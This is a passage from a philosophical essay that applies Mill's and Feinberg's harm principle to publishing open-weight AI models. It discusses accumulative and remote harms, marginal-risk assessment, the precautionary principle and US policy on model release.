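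Harcourt argues that this change has made the harm principle useless as a limit. Mill, Feinberg and other liberals treated harm as necessary but not sufficient for a restriction. Their principle protected liberty by ruling out laws against harmless conduct. But people can now show that almost any disputed conduct does more than trivial harm, so the principle rules out very little. It also provides no way to compare harms. Feinberg suggested considering how vital each interest is, how far other interests support it, and its moral quality, but admitted that legislators must in the end rely on their "own fallible judgment". *The Hollowness of the Harm Principle* (2004) similarly calls the principle an empty vessel into which people can pour any content they like.

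Both sides of the dispute over open weights appeal to harm. Supporters of restriction point to deepfakes, fraud and distrust, while opponents point to concentrated power and to users who lose a useful tool. Harcourt found the same pattern in the argument over drugs, where one side listed the harms of drug use and the other listed the harms of the war on drugs.

Harcourt considers several replies. One is that the principle still protects some conduct that many people think immoral, such as lying without fraud. This reply is little help to a publisher of weights, because publishing them clearly affects other people. Another is to blame whoever later does the harm, as opponents of gun control do when they say that people, not guns, kill people.

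A better reply is to check the facts. Harcourt re-examined a study that linked minor disorder to serious crime, and he accepts that readers could take his re-examination as an attempt to police claims of harm. He also quotes the American judge Frank Easterbrook, who thought the damage done by particular speech was hard to measure because so much of its effect comes through gradual socialisation. The damage done by machine-written propaganda is hard to measure for the same reason.

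Harcourt answers that checking facts is not enough, because other values had always provided most of the harm principle's limits. Mill relied on the ideal of human self-development, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart on a horror of needless suffering, and Feinberg on respect for persons. Writers who reduced the principle to the bare idea of harm removed these limits, so nearly every claim of harm could satisfy it.

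Harcourt is right that the word "harm" cannot settle the question by itself, but he underestimates how much evidence can help. People who argue that open-weight models cause harm are making a claim that others can test, which would not be true if they simply called the models wicked. Researchers can count the tools for making sexual deepfakes, for example, and can also point out that nobody knows how many fraudsters use open weights.

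Mill's principle also has some force when both sides can point to harm, because the burden of proof stays with whoever wants to coerce. Harcourt's argument is therefore strongest against the broad definition of harm, under which almost everything passes the first test. He did not think the principle's collapse was entirely bad, since people who notice more of the harms may make better decisions.

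### Six alleged harms under two definitions

The table applies Feinberg's definition and the broad one to six harms that people attribute to AI. A "yes" means that somebody suffers harm, not that the publisher of the weights is responsible for it.

| Alleged harm | Narrow definition: a wrongful setback to someone's interests | Broad definition: any bad consequence for others | What the hard cases depend on |
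|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes of a named person | Yes | Yes | Whether a picture that nobody else sees does harm |
| Fraud losses | Yes | Yes | How to count very small losses |
| A less trustworthy information environment | Only where a forgery or deception wrongs someone, unless citizens have a right to a trustworthy environment | Yes | Whether citizens have such a right |
| Lost jobs | No, unless someone breaks a contract or cheats | Yes, but Mill would normally tolerate it | Whether workers lose more than the public gains |
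| Dependence on AI | No, if the user chose it freely | Yes, but genuine consent rules out interference | Whether the consent is genuine, and who else suffers |
| Society's loss of control over its institutions | Only if someone violates people's rights | Yes | Whether there can be harm without a wrongdoer |

**Sexual deepfakes.** A deepfake that circulates damages its victim's privacy, reputation and peace of mind without her consent. The hard case is a man who makes such a picture of a colleague on his own computer, then deletes it without showing anyone. This case resembles Ripstein's nap. If she never finds out, it is hard to name a bad consequence for her, and the narrow definition covers the picture only if she has an interest in privacy that he can set back without her knowledge. Stewart could say more simply that he has violated her right. The case matters little to a general law,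 because police cannot tell in advance which pictures will stay private. Saunders accepts that the law may sometimes have to forbid harmless acts if that is the only way to prevent harmful ones.

The fear that many girls and young women feel about deepfakes is harder to classify. It is a harm in itself under the broad definition, but Stewart's objection applies, since a legislature that counted every widespread fear as a harm could forbid a great deal. But this fear differs from distaste because it is fear of a real wrong. It deserves roughly as much weight as the danger behind it, so a legislator should first find out how large that danger is.

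**Fraud.** Victims of fraud often hand over their money willingly, but consent obtained by deception does not count. Very small losses are harder to judge. A fraudster with a downloaded model might take two dollars from each of a million people. Feinberg left trivial harms out of his principle, but he also discussed how harms add up, and these total two million dollars. Each victim has also been wronged, however slightly. Fraud therefore fits the definition of harm, but it is difficult to use as a reason for restriction because evidence is lacking about how much of it depends on open weights.

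**A less trustworthy information environment.** Some of this harm consists of ordinary wrongs, which count as harm on either definition. Examples are sending a voter a forged notice with the wrong polling date and faking a politician's voice. The two definitions differ on a citizen who never meets a forgery but no longer believes any recording. That citizen has lost something useful, but on the narrow definition the loss is harm only if somebody has violated a right, and it is not obvious that anyone has a right to an environment where recordings are reliable.

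Smuha applies Feinberg's definition to society's own interests, such as democracy and the rule of law. Loss of trust would then count as harm under the narrow definition, but only if the conduct that causes it is wrongful. Forgery is wrongful, so a law aimed at it can rely on the narrow definition. A flood of honest but worthless machine-written articles may damage trust just as much, but the people who publish them deceive nobody, so a law aimed at such articles needs the broad definition.

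**Lost jobs.** The translator lost the agency as a customer, but she had no right to keep it, so on the narrow definition she was not harmed. On the broad definition she was harmed, but in a way that Mill said society should not interfere with. Neither definition entitles her to demand a law against the model.

Mill's remarks on over-population seem to reopen the question of whether lowering wages counts as harm, since he thought large families could wrong other workers by adding to the supply of labour. A capable model adds to that supply much faster, because a firm with enough hardware can start a thousand copies in a day, while a child takes many years to become a worker. If the state may forbid marriages partly to protect wages, it is hard to see why it may not even consider limits on a technology that lowers them.

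The comparison is imperfect, because Mill thought that each new worker in an overcrowded country needed as much food as the others but added less to the country's output, so the other workers lost and hardly anyone gained. A model that translates a contract for a few cents, however, also helps everyone who needs a contract translated, and Mill tolerated competition for the sake of such general benefits. His argument about population therefore applies to AI only if AI harms workers more than it benefits the public. This could happen if wages fell throughout the economy while most of the gains went to a few owners.

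Mill considered a similar case in his *Principles of Political Economy* (1848). He expected machinery to benefit workers in the end, but wrote that legislators should slow investment in it if that investment grew fast enough to cut seriously into the funds for employing them. So society may take a general fall in wages into account, but not a single translator's lost contract. Restricting open weights would then require economic evidence about open weights in particular. Even without them, closed models would have caused $13,000 of the translator's $15,000 loss.

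**Dependence on AI.** Suppose a clinic spends $50,000 a year on software. It switches to a free model that costs $10,000 a year to run, and three years later a new licence raises the cost to $45,000. The clinic is worse off than it was last year but better off than before it switched. The philosopher Unruh defines harm as being worse off than at some earlier time, or being badly off in absolute terms, so on his account the clinic seems to have been harmed. Critics object that the account misjudges temporary benefits, and the lower cost looks like one, since the clinic saved $120,000 over the three years and lost only the further savings it had hoped for.

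Consent gives a clearer answer than any baseline. If the clinic knew that later versions might cost more, it accepted the risk, and society has no reason to protect it, even under the broad definition. The answer changes if the developer hid something important about the model, if the user is a child, or if the person affected never made the choice, such as a patient whose treatment stops because the clinic can no longer work without the model.

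Adults sometimes choose badly because of advertising, social pressure or poor information. Saunders mentions that campaigners might argue on these grounds that people have not really consented to the harm from alcohol or unhealthy food. Someone could say the same about chatbots, but would need evidence that users do not understand what they are giving up. That evidence might justify a warning before it justified withholding the model.

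**Society's loss of control.** In the worst version of gradual disempowerment, people can no longer afford food or land because AI systems outbid them. They are worse off than before, and worse off than if society had kept control. But on the narrow definition they may not have been harmed, because no one violated anybody's rights. Each firm that replaced its staff was only competing, and each customer only bought the cheaper product. It is hard to accept a definition that counts a stolen wallet as harm but not the impoverishment of most people. Its defenders could reply that governments wrong their citizens if they let this happen, but that would make the government responsible and would not show that a developer had done wrong by publishing a model.

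In the milder version, people stay rich but their wishes count for less. Saunders leaves open a wider form of his principle, under which society could also prevent people from affecting the interests of others who haven't consented, even when the effect is good. Citizens could then object to losing their say even if they had gained money. But society would also have jurisdiction over many welcome changes that nobody had formally agreed to.

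Some loss of control begins with wrongs that even the narrow definition of harm covers. Smuha describes public officials who rely on an AI system for decisions about welfare benefits or tax fraud but cannot judge whether its answers are sound. If a person loses a benefit this way and cannot get an explanation or challenge the decision, the authority may have violated their right to fair treatment, whether it used an open model or a closed one. A legislature can forbid this without restricting the publication of weights.

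Circulated sexual deepfakes and losses from fraud therefore count as harm under either definition. Under either one, society has no grounds to interfere when an adult makes an informed choice to depend on a model or when someone loses a job in ordinary competition, even though the job loss is a harm under the broad definition. The choice of definition matters in two cases: a general decline of trust that doesn't come from deception, and a loss of control in which no one violates anyone's rights. Anyone who wants to restrict open weights on those grounds must defend the broad definition, and must then also count the hospital's loss of its model and the growing power of closed companies as harms.

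## Harms that add up through other people's choices

Fraud and sexual deepfakes count as harm under either definition, but the publisher of a model commits neither. Somebody else downloads the weights and misuses them, and could often have used another developer's model instead. Anyone who wants to restrict publication therefore has to explain why developers should answer for what strangers choose to do, and why one developer should answer for harm that many have contributed to.

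### Small contributions to a large harm

Feinberg called a harm accumulative when many people's actions together cause it and no single action would have been enough. In Kernohan's example from *Rights against Polluters*, no single car emits enough exhaust to harm anyone, but the fumes from many cars can reach an unhealthy level. Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, adds the examples of plastic bags, bottled water and bluefin tuna, which do negligible damage when one person buys them but serious damage when millions do.

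Such harms are hard to fit into Feinberg's definition, which requires a wrong as well as a setback. Suppose a river can safely absorb the waste of six factories, and ten stand on its banks. The water becomes unsafe to drink, but no owner's waste would have done harm by itself. Closing all ten factories would ruin the town. In *Harm to Others* (1984), Feinberg argued that the legislature should decide how much pollution to tolerate and allocate permits for it, taking into account how useful each activity is. Until it does, nobody can say which owners are taking more than their share, so blaming them for each discharge would be arbitrary. Once permits are allocated, an owner who exceeds theirs does wrong, even if the extra waste would be harmless alone.

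Duff and Marshall (2015), in *‘Abstract Endangerment’, Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*, explain how it can be fair to punish a harmless breach. The state may have good reason to regulate an activity to prevent harm, and citizens ought to obey a regulation that does this without burdening them unreasonably. Breaking it is then a wrong in itself. Such rules always catch some harmless conduct. For example, a few people can drive safely with more alcohol in their blood than the law allows. Duff and Marshall accept this because most drivers judge their own fitness badly, and an exception for safe drivers would encourage overconfident drivers to think it covered them.

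Derek Parfit thought a tiny contribution could be a harm in itself, partly because a pain can get worse by less than the sufferer can notice. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees with his conclusion but objects that he treats pain as typical of harm in general. A small contribution can also matter by making a harm slightly more likely, which better describes model weights. One more free model makes no difference to most fraudsters, but it slightly raises the chance that a particular fraudster will find one that suits him.

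Permits would work less well for model weights than for factory waste. A permit can limit a factory to putting one tonne of waste in the river, but a developer with a permit to publish one model may supply every fraudster who wants it, because anyone can copy the file. A legislature therefore cannot limit total misuse just by limiting the number of releases. Unlike waste, weights also cause harm only when someone decides to misuse them.

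### Answering for what strangers choose

The legal theorist Andreas von Hirsch calls a harm remote when an act leads to it only if something else also happens, such as similar acts accumulating or another person making a choice. Duff and Marshall give the example of someone who leaves a gun and ammunition in a car, where a thief may find them and later shoot somebody. Publishing model weights resembles this more than it resembles polluting a river, although many publishers contribute to the same harm.

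In *Crimes, Harms, and Wrongs* (2011), von Hirsch and Andrew Simester begin with a calculation that most legislators would recognise. According to Ferzan's 2013 review, *Prevention, Wrongdoing, and the Harm Principle's Breaking Point*, the legislator weighs the gravity and likelihood of the eventual harm against the social value of the conduct and the freedom that people would lose, then checks that the law would not infringe rights such as privacy or free expression.

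Simester and von Hirsch think this calculation gives too little protection where the harm depends on someone else's crime, because it treats freedom as just one more factor to weigh. A large enough harm could then justify restraining a person who had hardly anything to do with it. They argue that the state must treat people as separate individuals, each responsible for their own actions. It may restrain one person because of what others will do only if it can fairly impute the harm to that person, which usually requires some "normative involvement" in the others' choices.

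Advocating a crime or advising a criminal counts as involvement, but merely doing something that others may imitate does not. *The Moral Limits of Criminalizing Remote Harms* similarly objects to punishing people for begging on the theory that beggars attract criminals by making a neighbourhood look unpoliced. For people who supply products, Simester and von Hirsch propose a test based on the product's core function. A car passes because it has legitimate uses, even though robbers escape in cars, while a military flamethrower fails because it has none. In borderline cases, they would also require proof that the supplier intended a criminal use.

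A general-purpose language model is like the car. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma) describes WormGPT, a tool built on the open model GPT-J for writing malware and convincing phishing emails. If its makers offered it to criminals for that purpose, they were involved in the resulting frauds in a way that the publisher of GPT-J was not. The test also separates Stable Diffusion from a variant trained to make sexual pictures of one real woman. "Llama 2 Uncensored" is a borderline case, because criminals want a model without safety features, but so do some security teams, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

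Von Hirsch (2014), in *Harm and Wrongdoing in Criminalisation Theory*, adds that a supplier need not always intend or even foresee a crime to be answerable for it. Responsibility depends on how far the supplier's conduct supports the criminal's choice. He contrasts this with Feinberg, who would have allowed a ban on violent fiction if its author recklessly or negligently contributed to real violence. Von Hirsch also uses fair imputation to answer Harcourt's complaint that the harm principle no longer rules anything out. It is easy to argue that some conduct will eventually lead to harm, but much harder to show that the person who engaged in it should answer for that harm.

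Ferzan finds this account of involvement too narrow. She asks why someone who leaves out a potential weapon for no good reason should escape responsibility just because another person has to pick it up. She quotes the legal philosopher Michael Moore's view that nobody has a moral privilege to send a jogger across Central Park at night to buy cigarettes. In her view, the issue is whether the risk was unjustified. She admits that this only relocates the problem, because someone must still decide which risks are justified.

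Her objection is convincing when a developer ignores a serious and obvious risk that it could easily reduce. Stability AI did not advocate sexual deepfakes, and its image generators have many innocent uses, so under the core-function test it might bear no responsibility. Yet it could have filtered pornography out of the first versions' training data, as it did for version 2.0. Ferzan's approach would let a legislator ask whether the company had a good reason for leaving the material in. It would not make every publisher responsible for every foreseeable crime, a rule that would bring back the problem Mill saw in preventive laws.

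A developer's responsibility also depends on what it could still have controlled. *Responsibility follows control*, a July 2026 essay by the founder of the open-source publishing software Drupal, makes the developer responsible for training, testing and the decision to release. It makes the site that distributes the weights responsible for checking files and showing where they came from, the company that builds a product responsible for what the model may do there, and users responsible for deliberate misuse. The essay notes that in many American states, a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who then injures somebody. This comparison suits a company that hosts a model, because it can see what its customers ask for. A publisher of weights never sees the customer, so it can be careless only in what it makes and releases.

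### Causing harm or preventing it

Mill's interpreters disagree about whether he would let society restrain someone who publishes model weights that others use to do harm. On the broader reading of his principle, society may restrain anyone if that prevents harm, while the narrower reading lets it restrain only people who cause harm. In 2024 Tunick defended a strict form of the narrower reading, under which society may interfere only with the proximate cause of a harm. A person is no longer the proximate cause if someone else freely chooses to do the harm. A publisher of weights could then answer any complaint about fraud by saying that the fraudster chose to commit it.

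Tunick relied on evidence that Mill gave to a Royal Commission about the Contagious Diseases Acts of 1866 and 1869. The Acts tried to limit venereal disease by subjecting prostitutes to medical examination. Mill objected that they interfered with the women and left their male clients alone, although the clients were the ones who infected innocent people. Tunick thought this objection made sense only if society must leave alone anyone who is not the proximate cause of the harm.

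Saunders, who proposed the consent-based version of the principle, replied in *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* that Mill never exempted the women. Mill objected to singling them out, and told the commission that if the state examined anybody, it should examine both sexes or, failing that, only the men. Saunders attributes Mill's preference for examining the men to the drawbacks of examining women. Mill thought examinations were much more degrading for women, and he worried that the state would seem to condone prostitution by inspecting prostitutes.

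Several of Mill's other remarks support this reply. He thought the law might punish a person who instigates the killing of a tyrant, if an attempt follows and there is "at least a probable connexion" between the instigation and the attempt. He also thought a policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty, even though other people commit the crimes the policeman fails to stop. In a letter of 1868, Mill wanted the law to do more against those who receive stolen goods, because without them nobody could make a career of theft.

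Saunders is right that Mill did not always consider only the proximate cause. But Saunders accepts that these examples do not prove the broadest reading, since everyone in them contributes to the harm in some way. In 1988, Samuel LaSelva suggested an intermediate position, that society may restrain anyone who is part of the sequence of events leading to the harm. This fits the examples well, though it is harder to reconcile with Mill's view that the law may compel a bystander to save a life. On LaSelva's reading, a fraudster's free choice to misuse a model does not prevent society from restraining its publisher.

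Mill's examples give only limited support to restricting publishers. The instigator urges the killing, the receiver of stolen goods lives off theft, and the policeman has accepted a duty to prevent crime. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model has no such connection with fraud, though someone who sells a version made for fraud does. Mill's evidence to the commission also suggests that society should first pursue the people who do the damage, where it can find them. It often cannot find people who misuse private copies of a model, which is the best reason to consider restricting the publisher as well.

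### The keeper of the gambling-house

Mill came closest to discussing the publisher's situation when he wrote about people who make a living from other people's vices. He thought society must tolerate gambling, because gamblers risk only their own money, but he could not decide whether a person should be free to run a gambling house.

In favour of the gambling-house keeper, Mill suggested that an otherwise permissible activity cannot become a crime just because someone makes a living from it. If people may gamble, others may encourage or discourage them. Against the keeper, he suggested that the state may treat it as at least an open question whether gambling is bad, and so may protect people's choices from the influence of someone who profits if they gamble. Gamblers could still play at home or in private clubs, and the law could at least force public gambling-houses to operate discreetly.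 Mill saw "considerable force" in the arguments against the keeper, but would not say whether they justified "the moral anomaly of punishing the accessary" while the gambler went free.

Tunick (2022), in *John Stuart Mill's Passage on Pimps and the Limits on Free Speech*, examines the same passage, which also discusses people who procure clients for prostitutes. He points out that if Mill were worried about harm to others, the profit would be irrelevant, because a procurer who worked for nothing could do just as much damage. He concludes that Mill was instead considering punishing procurers because they manipulate people's decisions and promote what the state believes to be immoral.

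Mill was troubled by punishing someone for helping people gamble when the gamblers themselves had done nothing punishable. A developer cannot use this case to avoid responsibility for fraud. Fraud is punishable, so a law that also restrained someone who helped a fraudster would not raise the same problem.

The case is more relevant to people who use AI in ways that affect only themselves, such as a lonely man who spends every evening talking to a chatbot. In such cases, Mill's worry about profit applies more to closed services than to open weights, because a company that charges for each conversation earns more if the man cannot stop, while a developer that gives its model away earns nothing from his extra hours.

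Mill opposed prohibiting the sale of alcohol because he thought society needed sellers to supply the customers who drink sensibly. But sellers also profit from drunkenness, and he called their interest in promoting it "a real evil" that justified the state in imposing restrictions and requiring guarantees. Developers of open-weight models also serve many legitimate users, so the comparison favours conditions on publication over a ban. It supports even those conditions only weakly, because developers do not usually gain when criminals misuse their models. The comparison applies better to a website that attracts visitors by hosting tools for sexual deepfakes.

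### Measuring what a release adds

If a developer may have to answer for what others do with its model, a regulator needs to know how much difference the model makes. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring a model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what closed models and older technology already make possible. The paper sets out a six-step framework for this and applies it to sexual images of people who have not consented.

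1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst specifies who might misuse the model and how. In this case, individuals and online groups make sexual images of public figures and people they know.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** People had long used Photoshop for this purpose, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had already made more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Social media companies can remove the images, and a non-profit organisation coordinates removal across several platforms.
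4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** Users can adapt an open model to depict a particular person, and people without technical skill can then use the adapted version. They can also get round safeguards that a closed developer could enforce.
5. **Consider new defences.** Many image models run on a laptop or even a phone, so preventing their spread is generally not feasible. Cracking down on versions made for sexual images of real people is.
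6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** Existing models will remain available for misuse even if future ones have strong safeguards, and some of the misuse will take place on encrypted or anonymous platforms.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk in this case, but not in the case of software that searches automatically for security flaws. Attackers already had such software, defenders could use AI too, and there was no evidence in early 2024 that criminals had successfully used open models for this purpose. But the second conclusion rested on two stated assumptions, that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. The open models of autumn 2026, which could build complete exploits, put both assumptions in doubt, so the analysis needs repeating.

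Kapoor and colleagues also used the framework to assess seven earlier studies of misuse, and found that six skipped or only partly completed some of its steps. Those studies did not show that open models increased the risk to society, though they were not necessarily wrong. The framework does not weigh the added risk against the benefits of release, and it cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. It may also show that developers and social media companies need to act together, but it gives them no means of doing so.

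Marginal risk soon became a standard idea in policy, and it informed the US government's decision in 2024 not to restrict open weights. OpenAI compared its gpt-oss models with existing models before publishing them in August 2025. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the larger model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot performed about as well, which suggested that releasing another would add little risk. Yet in November 2026 the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* found that most evaluations still did not compare models systematically with existing alternatives. It also said that a comparison on the day of release cannot establish how much harm will follow, because users may later weaken a model's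 safeguards through further training.

Critics mainly object to the choice of comparison. Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe* calls it a "moving target" that developers set without outside oversight. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* reports that some companies may now relax their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. If every company does this, safeguards can steadily weaken while each company claims to have added almost no risk.

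### Ten equivalent models

Suppose there are 1,000,000 possible cases of misuse a year, and none can happen without an open model. Ten developers publish equally capable models one after another. Some criminals won't hear of a given model or be able to run it, so each release enables half of the cases that earlier releases did not. The first release then adds 500,000 cases, the second 250,000 and the tenth about 977. Together, the ten releases enable about 999,000 cases.

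A regulator who compared each release with the models already available might block the first and permit the tenth, although both developers did the same thing. The verdicts would differ only because of the order of release, which is a poor basis for blame.

It is also a poor guide to what a ban would achieve. If the regulator blocked any one model and the other nine came out anyway, they would still enable about 998,000 cases, so the ban would prevent only about 977. A ban on five would prevent only about 30,000, or 3% of the total. Each of the ten developers could truthfully say that stopping it alone would make hardly any difference, even though stopping all ten would prevent almost a million cases.

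Most of the protection comes from stopping the last publisher. If nine of the ten models were blocked, the remaining one would still enable 500,000 cases. A country that could restrain only its own developers would therefore burden them and prevent very few cases, unless foreign developers were far behind. If no other model would be ready for a year, delaying the first would prevent 500,000 cases during that year. The case for restricting equivalent models is therefore weak without an agreement that covers nearly all capable developers.

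Feinberg's permits would not solve the problem. A legislature willing to tolerate 100,000 cases could not grant even one permit, because the first model would enable 500,000.

Each later model also adds less benefit. If the ten models are equally useful to hospitals, few hospitals need the tenth, so a developer that cites its low marginal risk should also admit its low marginal benefit. A ban on the tenth model alone would therefore take away little benefit, but it would also prevent little harm, and its supporters bear the burden of proof.

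### Fifty small steps

Suppose instead that fifty models come out over several years, each a little more capable than the last, and that each release raises the yearly number of serious incidents by 2% over the previous level. If the number starts at 100, the first release adds two incidents. A regulator who permitted any release that added less than 5% would permit all fifty, and by the end there would be about 269 incidents a year.

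The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this danger to a frog's in slowly heating water. It proposes deciding in advance how much risk is tolerable and judging each addition against that fixed limit. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about what they compare a new model with. Some comparisons use a world without modern AI, such as one with only 2023 technology, and others include the most dangerous models already available. The second kind can make every model look safe even as the total risk becomes unacceptable.

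With a fixed limit of 150 incidents, the regulator would permit twenty releases, which bring the number to about 149, and block the twenty-first. This would prevent about 120 incidents a year by the end of the series. The twenty-first developer could complain that its model adds only three incidents, hardly more than models the regulator had allowed. Drawing on Feinberg's permits, the regulator could reply that the developer would be exceeding a limit the legislature had set for everybody. But the legislature would still have to decide who may publish before the limit is reached, and first come, first served would favour the companies already ahead.

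A fixed limit cannot undo earlier releases. If the number of incidents had already reached 200 when the legislature chose a limit of 150, blocking the next model would prevent four incidents but would not bring the number down. A regulator therefore needs to assess both how far the total risk has grown from a fixed starting point and what blocking each new model would achieve, given what criminals can already use.

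After nine equivalent models have been released, the total harm is alarming, but blocking the tenth would do almost no good. In the series of fifty, blocking a release does some good at every stage, because each model adds something that the earlier ones lack. Before blocking a model, a regulator should therefore find out whether it lets people do kinds of damage that earlier models don't.

Comparing open models with the best closed ones can hide a steady rise in risk. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier. If closed models keep improving, an open model can stay well below them and still be more dangerous than any model from a few years earlier. Criminals may also have no access to the closed model, as with the American one that Zhipu's model matched in September 2026. Publishing an open model with the same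 abilities could then add a great deal of risk.

Under the test in the Drupal founder's essay, a government could block a release only if the model made catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do and blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. The second condition sensibly allows the tenth equivalent model, since blocking it would do little to reduce the danger. But the first would allow all fifty small steps, because none of them alone makes catastrophic harm much easier. It also leaves out fraud and ordinary abuse, however large the total harm.

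The *International AI Safety Report* points out that better defences can keep the added risk low even as models improve, so the total need not rise. If banks, hospitals and software companies cut the number of incidents by 2% after each release, the number would be slightly below 100 after fifty releases. A fixed limit should therefore apply to the harm that remains after these defences, and a government that could strengthen them cheaply would have less reason to restrict anyone.

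## How certain a future harm must be, and what testing can show

A regulator who wants to keep total harm below a limit has to predict how much the next release will add. Mill let society act on a "definite risk" of damage but never quantified it. His example of the policeman drunk on duty suggests that a small chance of harm can be enough. The dispute is about how small that chance may be and what evidence of it a legislator needs.

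### Weighing probability against size

In *Harm to Others*, Feinberg proposed that the graver a possible harm is, the less probable it needs to be before the state may forbid the conduct that threatens it. The legislator then weighs the risk, which combines gravity and probability, against the value of the conduct. The more useful the conduct, the more reasonable it is to accept a given risk.

One model might have a one-in-a-thousand chance of enabling an attack that would cost banks $50 billion, and another an even chance of enabling fraud worth $100 million. The expected loss from each is $50 million. If the first model would also save hospitals $200 million that they couldn't save any other way, publishing it might be reasonable. If the second model's only benefit were writing birthday poems, a legislator would have more reason to restrict it than the first, even though the harm it might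 enable is five hundred times smaller.

American judges use a similar calculation for negligence. Under Judge Learned Hand's formula, people should take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of an injury multiplied by the loss. Critics object that this adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. The money a hospital saves by using an open-weight model does nothing for a woman whose colleague uses the same model to make sexual pictures of her. The same objection applies to Feinberg's rule, which is most convincing when the people at risk also benefit, as a bank's customers do if the bank uses the model to find flaws in its own software.

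*Harm Principles* explains that Feinberg begins with a presumption of liberty, which only certain kinds of reason, such as preventing harm to others, can help to rebut. If a legislator cannot tell whether the risk outweighs the value of publication, the presumption stands and the developer may publish.

In summarising his theory in *Harm to Self*, Feinberg (1986) wrote that legislators need "mediating maxims", including rules for assessing risk, to apply the harm principle to moderately probable harms. He admitted that with these additions the principle "loses all semblance of factual simplicity and normative neutrality". Two legislators can accept these rules and still disagree about how valuable a free model is, or how bad it would be if people stopped trusting recordings.

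For slow harms, nobody has reliable figures to put into the rule. One expert might give a 2% chance that open weights will seriously damage trust in elections within ten years, another might say 40%, and neither could point to a record of similar cases. Very large harms cause a different problem. If a permanent loss of human influence is a million times worse than a bank breach, a one-in-a-million chance of it weighs as much as a certain breach. Anyone can suggest a chance that small, and can do so for closed models or a ban as easily as for open weights.

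A legislator therefore needs a test that a prediction must pass before its probability counts. Mill supplied none, but his word "definite" suggests one. A risk could count as definite once the people who fear it can say who would suffer and by what steps, and can name something that would show they were wrong. The fear that criminals will use a model to break into hospital computer systems easily passes this test, but a fear that open weights will make society worse in some unspecified way fails it, however probable its supporters think that is. A risk that passes may still be improbable, and Feinberg's rule can then help decide whether it justifies a restriction.

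### The precautionary principle

In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent environmental harm. This weak form of the precautionary principle lets a government act without proof, but still requires it to have some evidence of a threat and to consider the cost of the measure. Mill could have accepted this principle, since he thought probable damage might justify interference.

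The strong form of the precautionary principle reverses the burden of proof. A conference of environmentalists at Wingspread, Wisconsin, declared in 1998 that whoever proposes a risky activity should have to show that it is safe. The United Nations' World Charter for Nature (1982) had already suggested that activities should not go ahead while their possible harms are not fully understood. Under such a rule, a developer would have to show that its model will not weaken public trust over the next decade. No developer could show this, so the rule would amount to a ban.

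Mill put the burden of proof on those who want to restrain other people, so the strong form conflicts with his principle when a state imposes it. A company may still apply it to its own models. DeepSeek's release policy comes close to doing this. If a model matches the leading closed systems in a risk area, the policy requires a documented margin of safety before publication.

The physicist Freeman Dyson complained that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids people to weigh harms against benefits. Critics also object that it can rule out every option. A ban on open weights might concentrate power in a few companies, and nobody can prove that it won't, so a government that followed the principle strictly could neither permit publication nor forbid it. Others find the principle too vague to apply, and one study counted fourteen versions of it in treaties and declarations.

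The first two objections don't apply to the weak form, because it allows for drawbacks on both sides. But it gives a legislator little guidance, because it doesn't specify how much evidence of a threat is enough. Someone who accepts it still needs Feinberg's rule, or something like it, to decide whether a particular measure's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

### Letting evidence decide

Many people want to decide whether to restrict open weights one model at a time, based on evidence, which is a middle position between restricting them now and waiting for demonstrated harm. The US government took this position in 2024. In an executive order on AI, President Biden had asked the Commerce Department for advice on open weights. The department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, invited public comment, received 332 responses and published its findings that July.

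NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) concluded that the evidence could not show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It considered only the marginal risk of open models. It recommended that the government choose indicators and thresholds in advance and collect evidence through research and, if necessary, compulsory audits. It also recommended tracking how long open models took to match the abilities of the leading closed ones. If the risks grew, the government could restrict access to models or reduce the risks in some other way.

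NTIA also identified the main weakness of its own plan, which was that unless research and monitoring improved, evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after developers had built or released the dangerous models. A government that waits for such evidence may be too late to restrict those models.

Events since then have partly confirmed this. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, but the government kept testing models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, published the weights of its GLM-5.2 model on 16 June 2026. CAISI finished assessing the model on 8 July and judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. By then the weights had been public for three weeks. Such an assessment can serve as a warning to banks and hospitals and inform the next decision, but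 it comes too late to affect the model's release.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a think-tank report, therefore warned against waiting for clear evidence of harm. Nobody had yet seen catastrophic misuse of open weights on a wide scale, but the report considered it a mistake to take this as evidence of safety. It proposed tiered release, in which a developer opens a model further as the developer demonstrates that doing so is safe. Most models would stay open to everybody. If a model exceeded a risk threshold but was valuable to science, only researchers with checked credentials could download it, much as researchers now apply for access to the medical records in the UK Biobank. Other researchers could run experiments on it in a "sandbox", a closed environment from which they could not take the weights.

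Özcan and colleagues accepted that some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without them. They also described what happens when each company sets its own standard. In 2025 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as a model that might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and kept it closed with extra precautions. Meanwhile, DeepSeek published a version of R1 that scored higher on general tests of ability. This suggests that DeepSeek's model may have been as dangerous, but the evidence is weak because general ability is a poor guide to whether a model can help with weapons.

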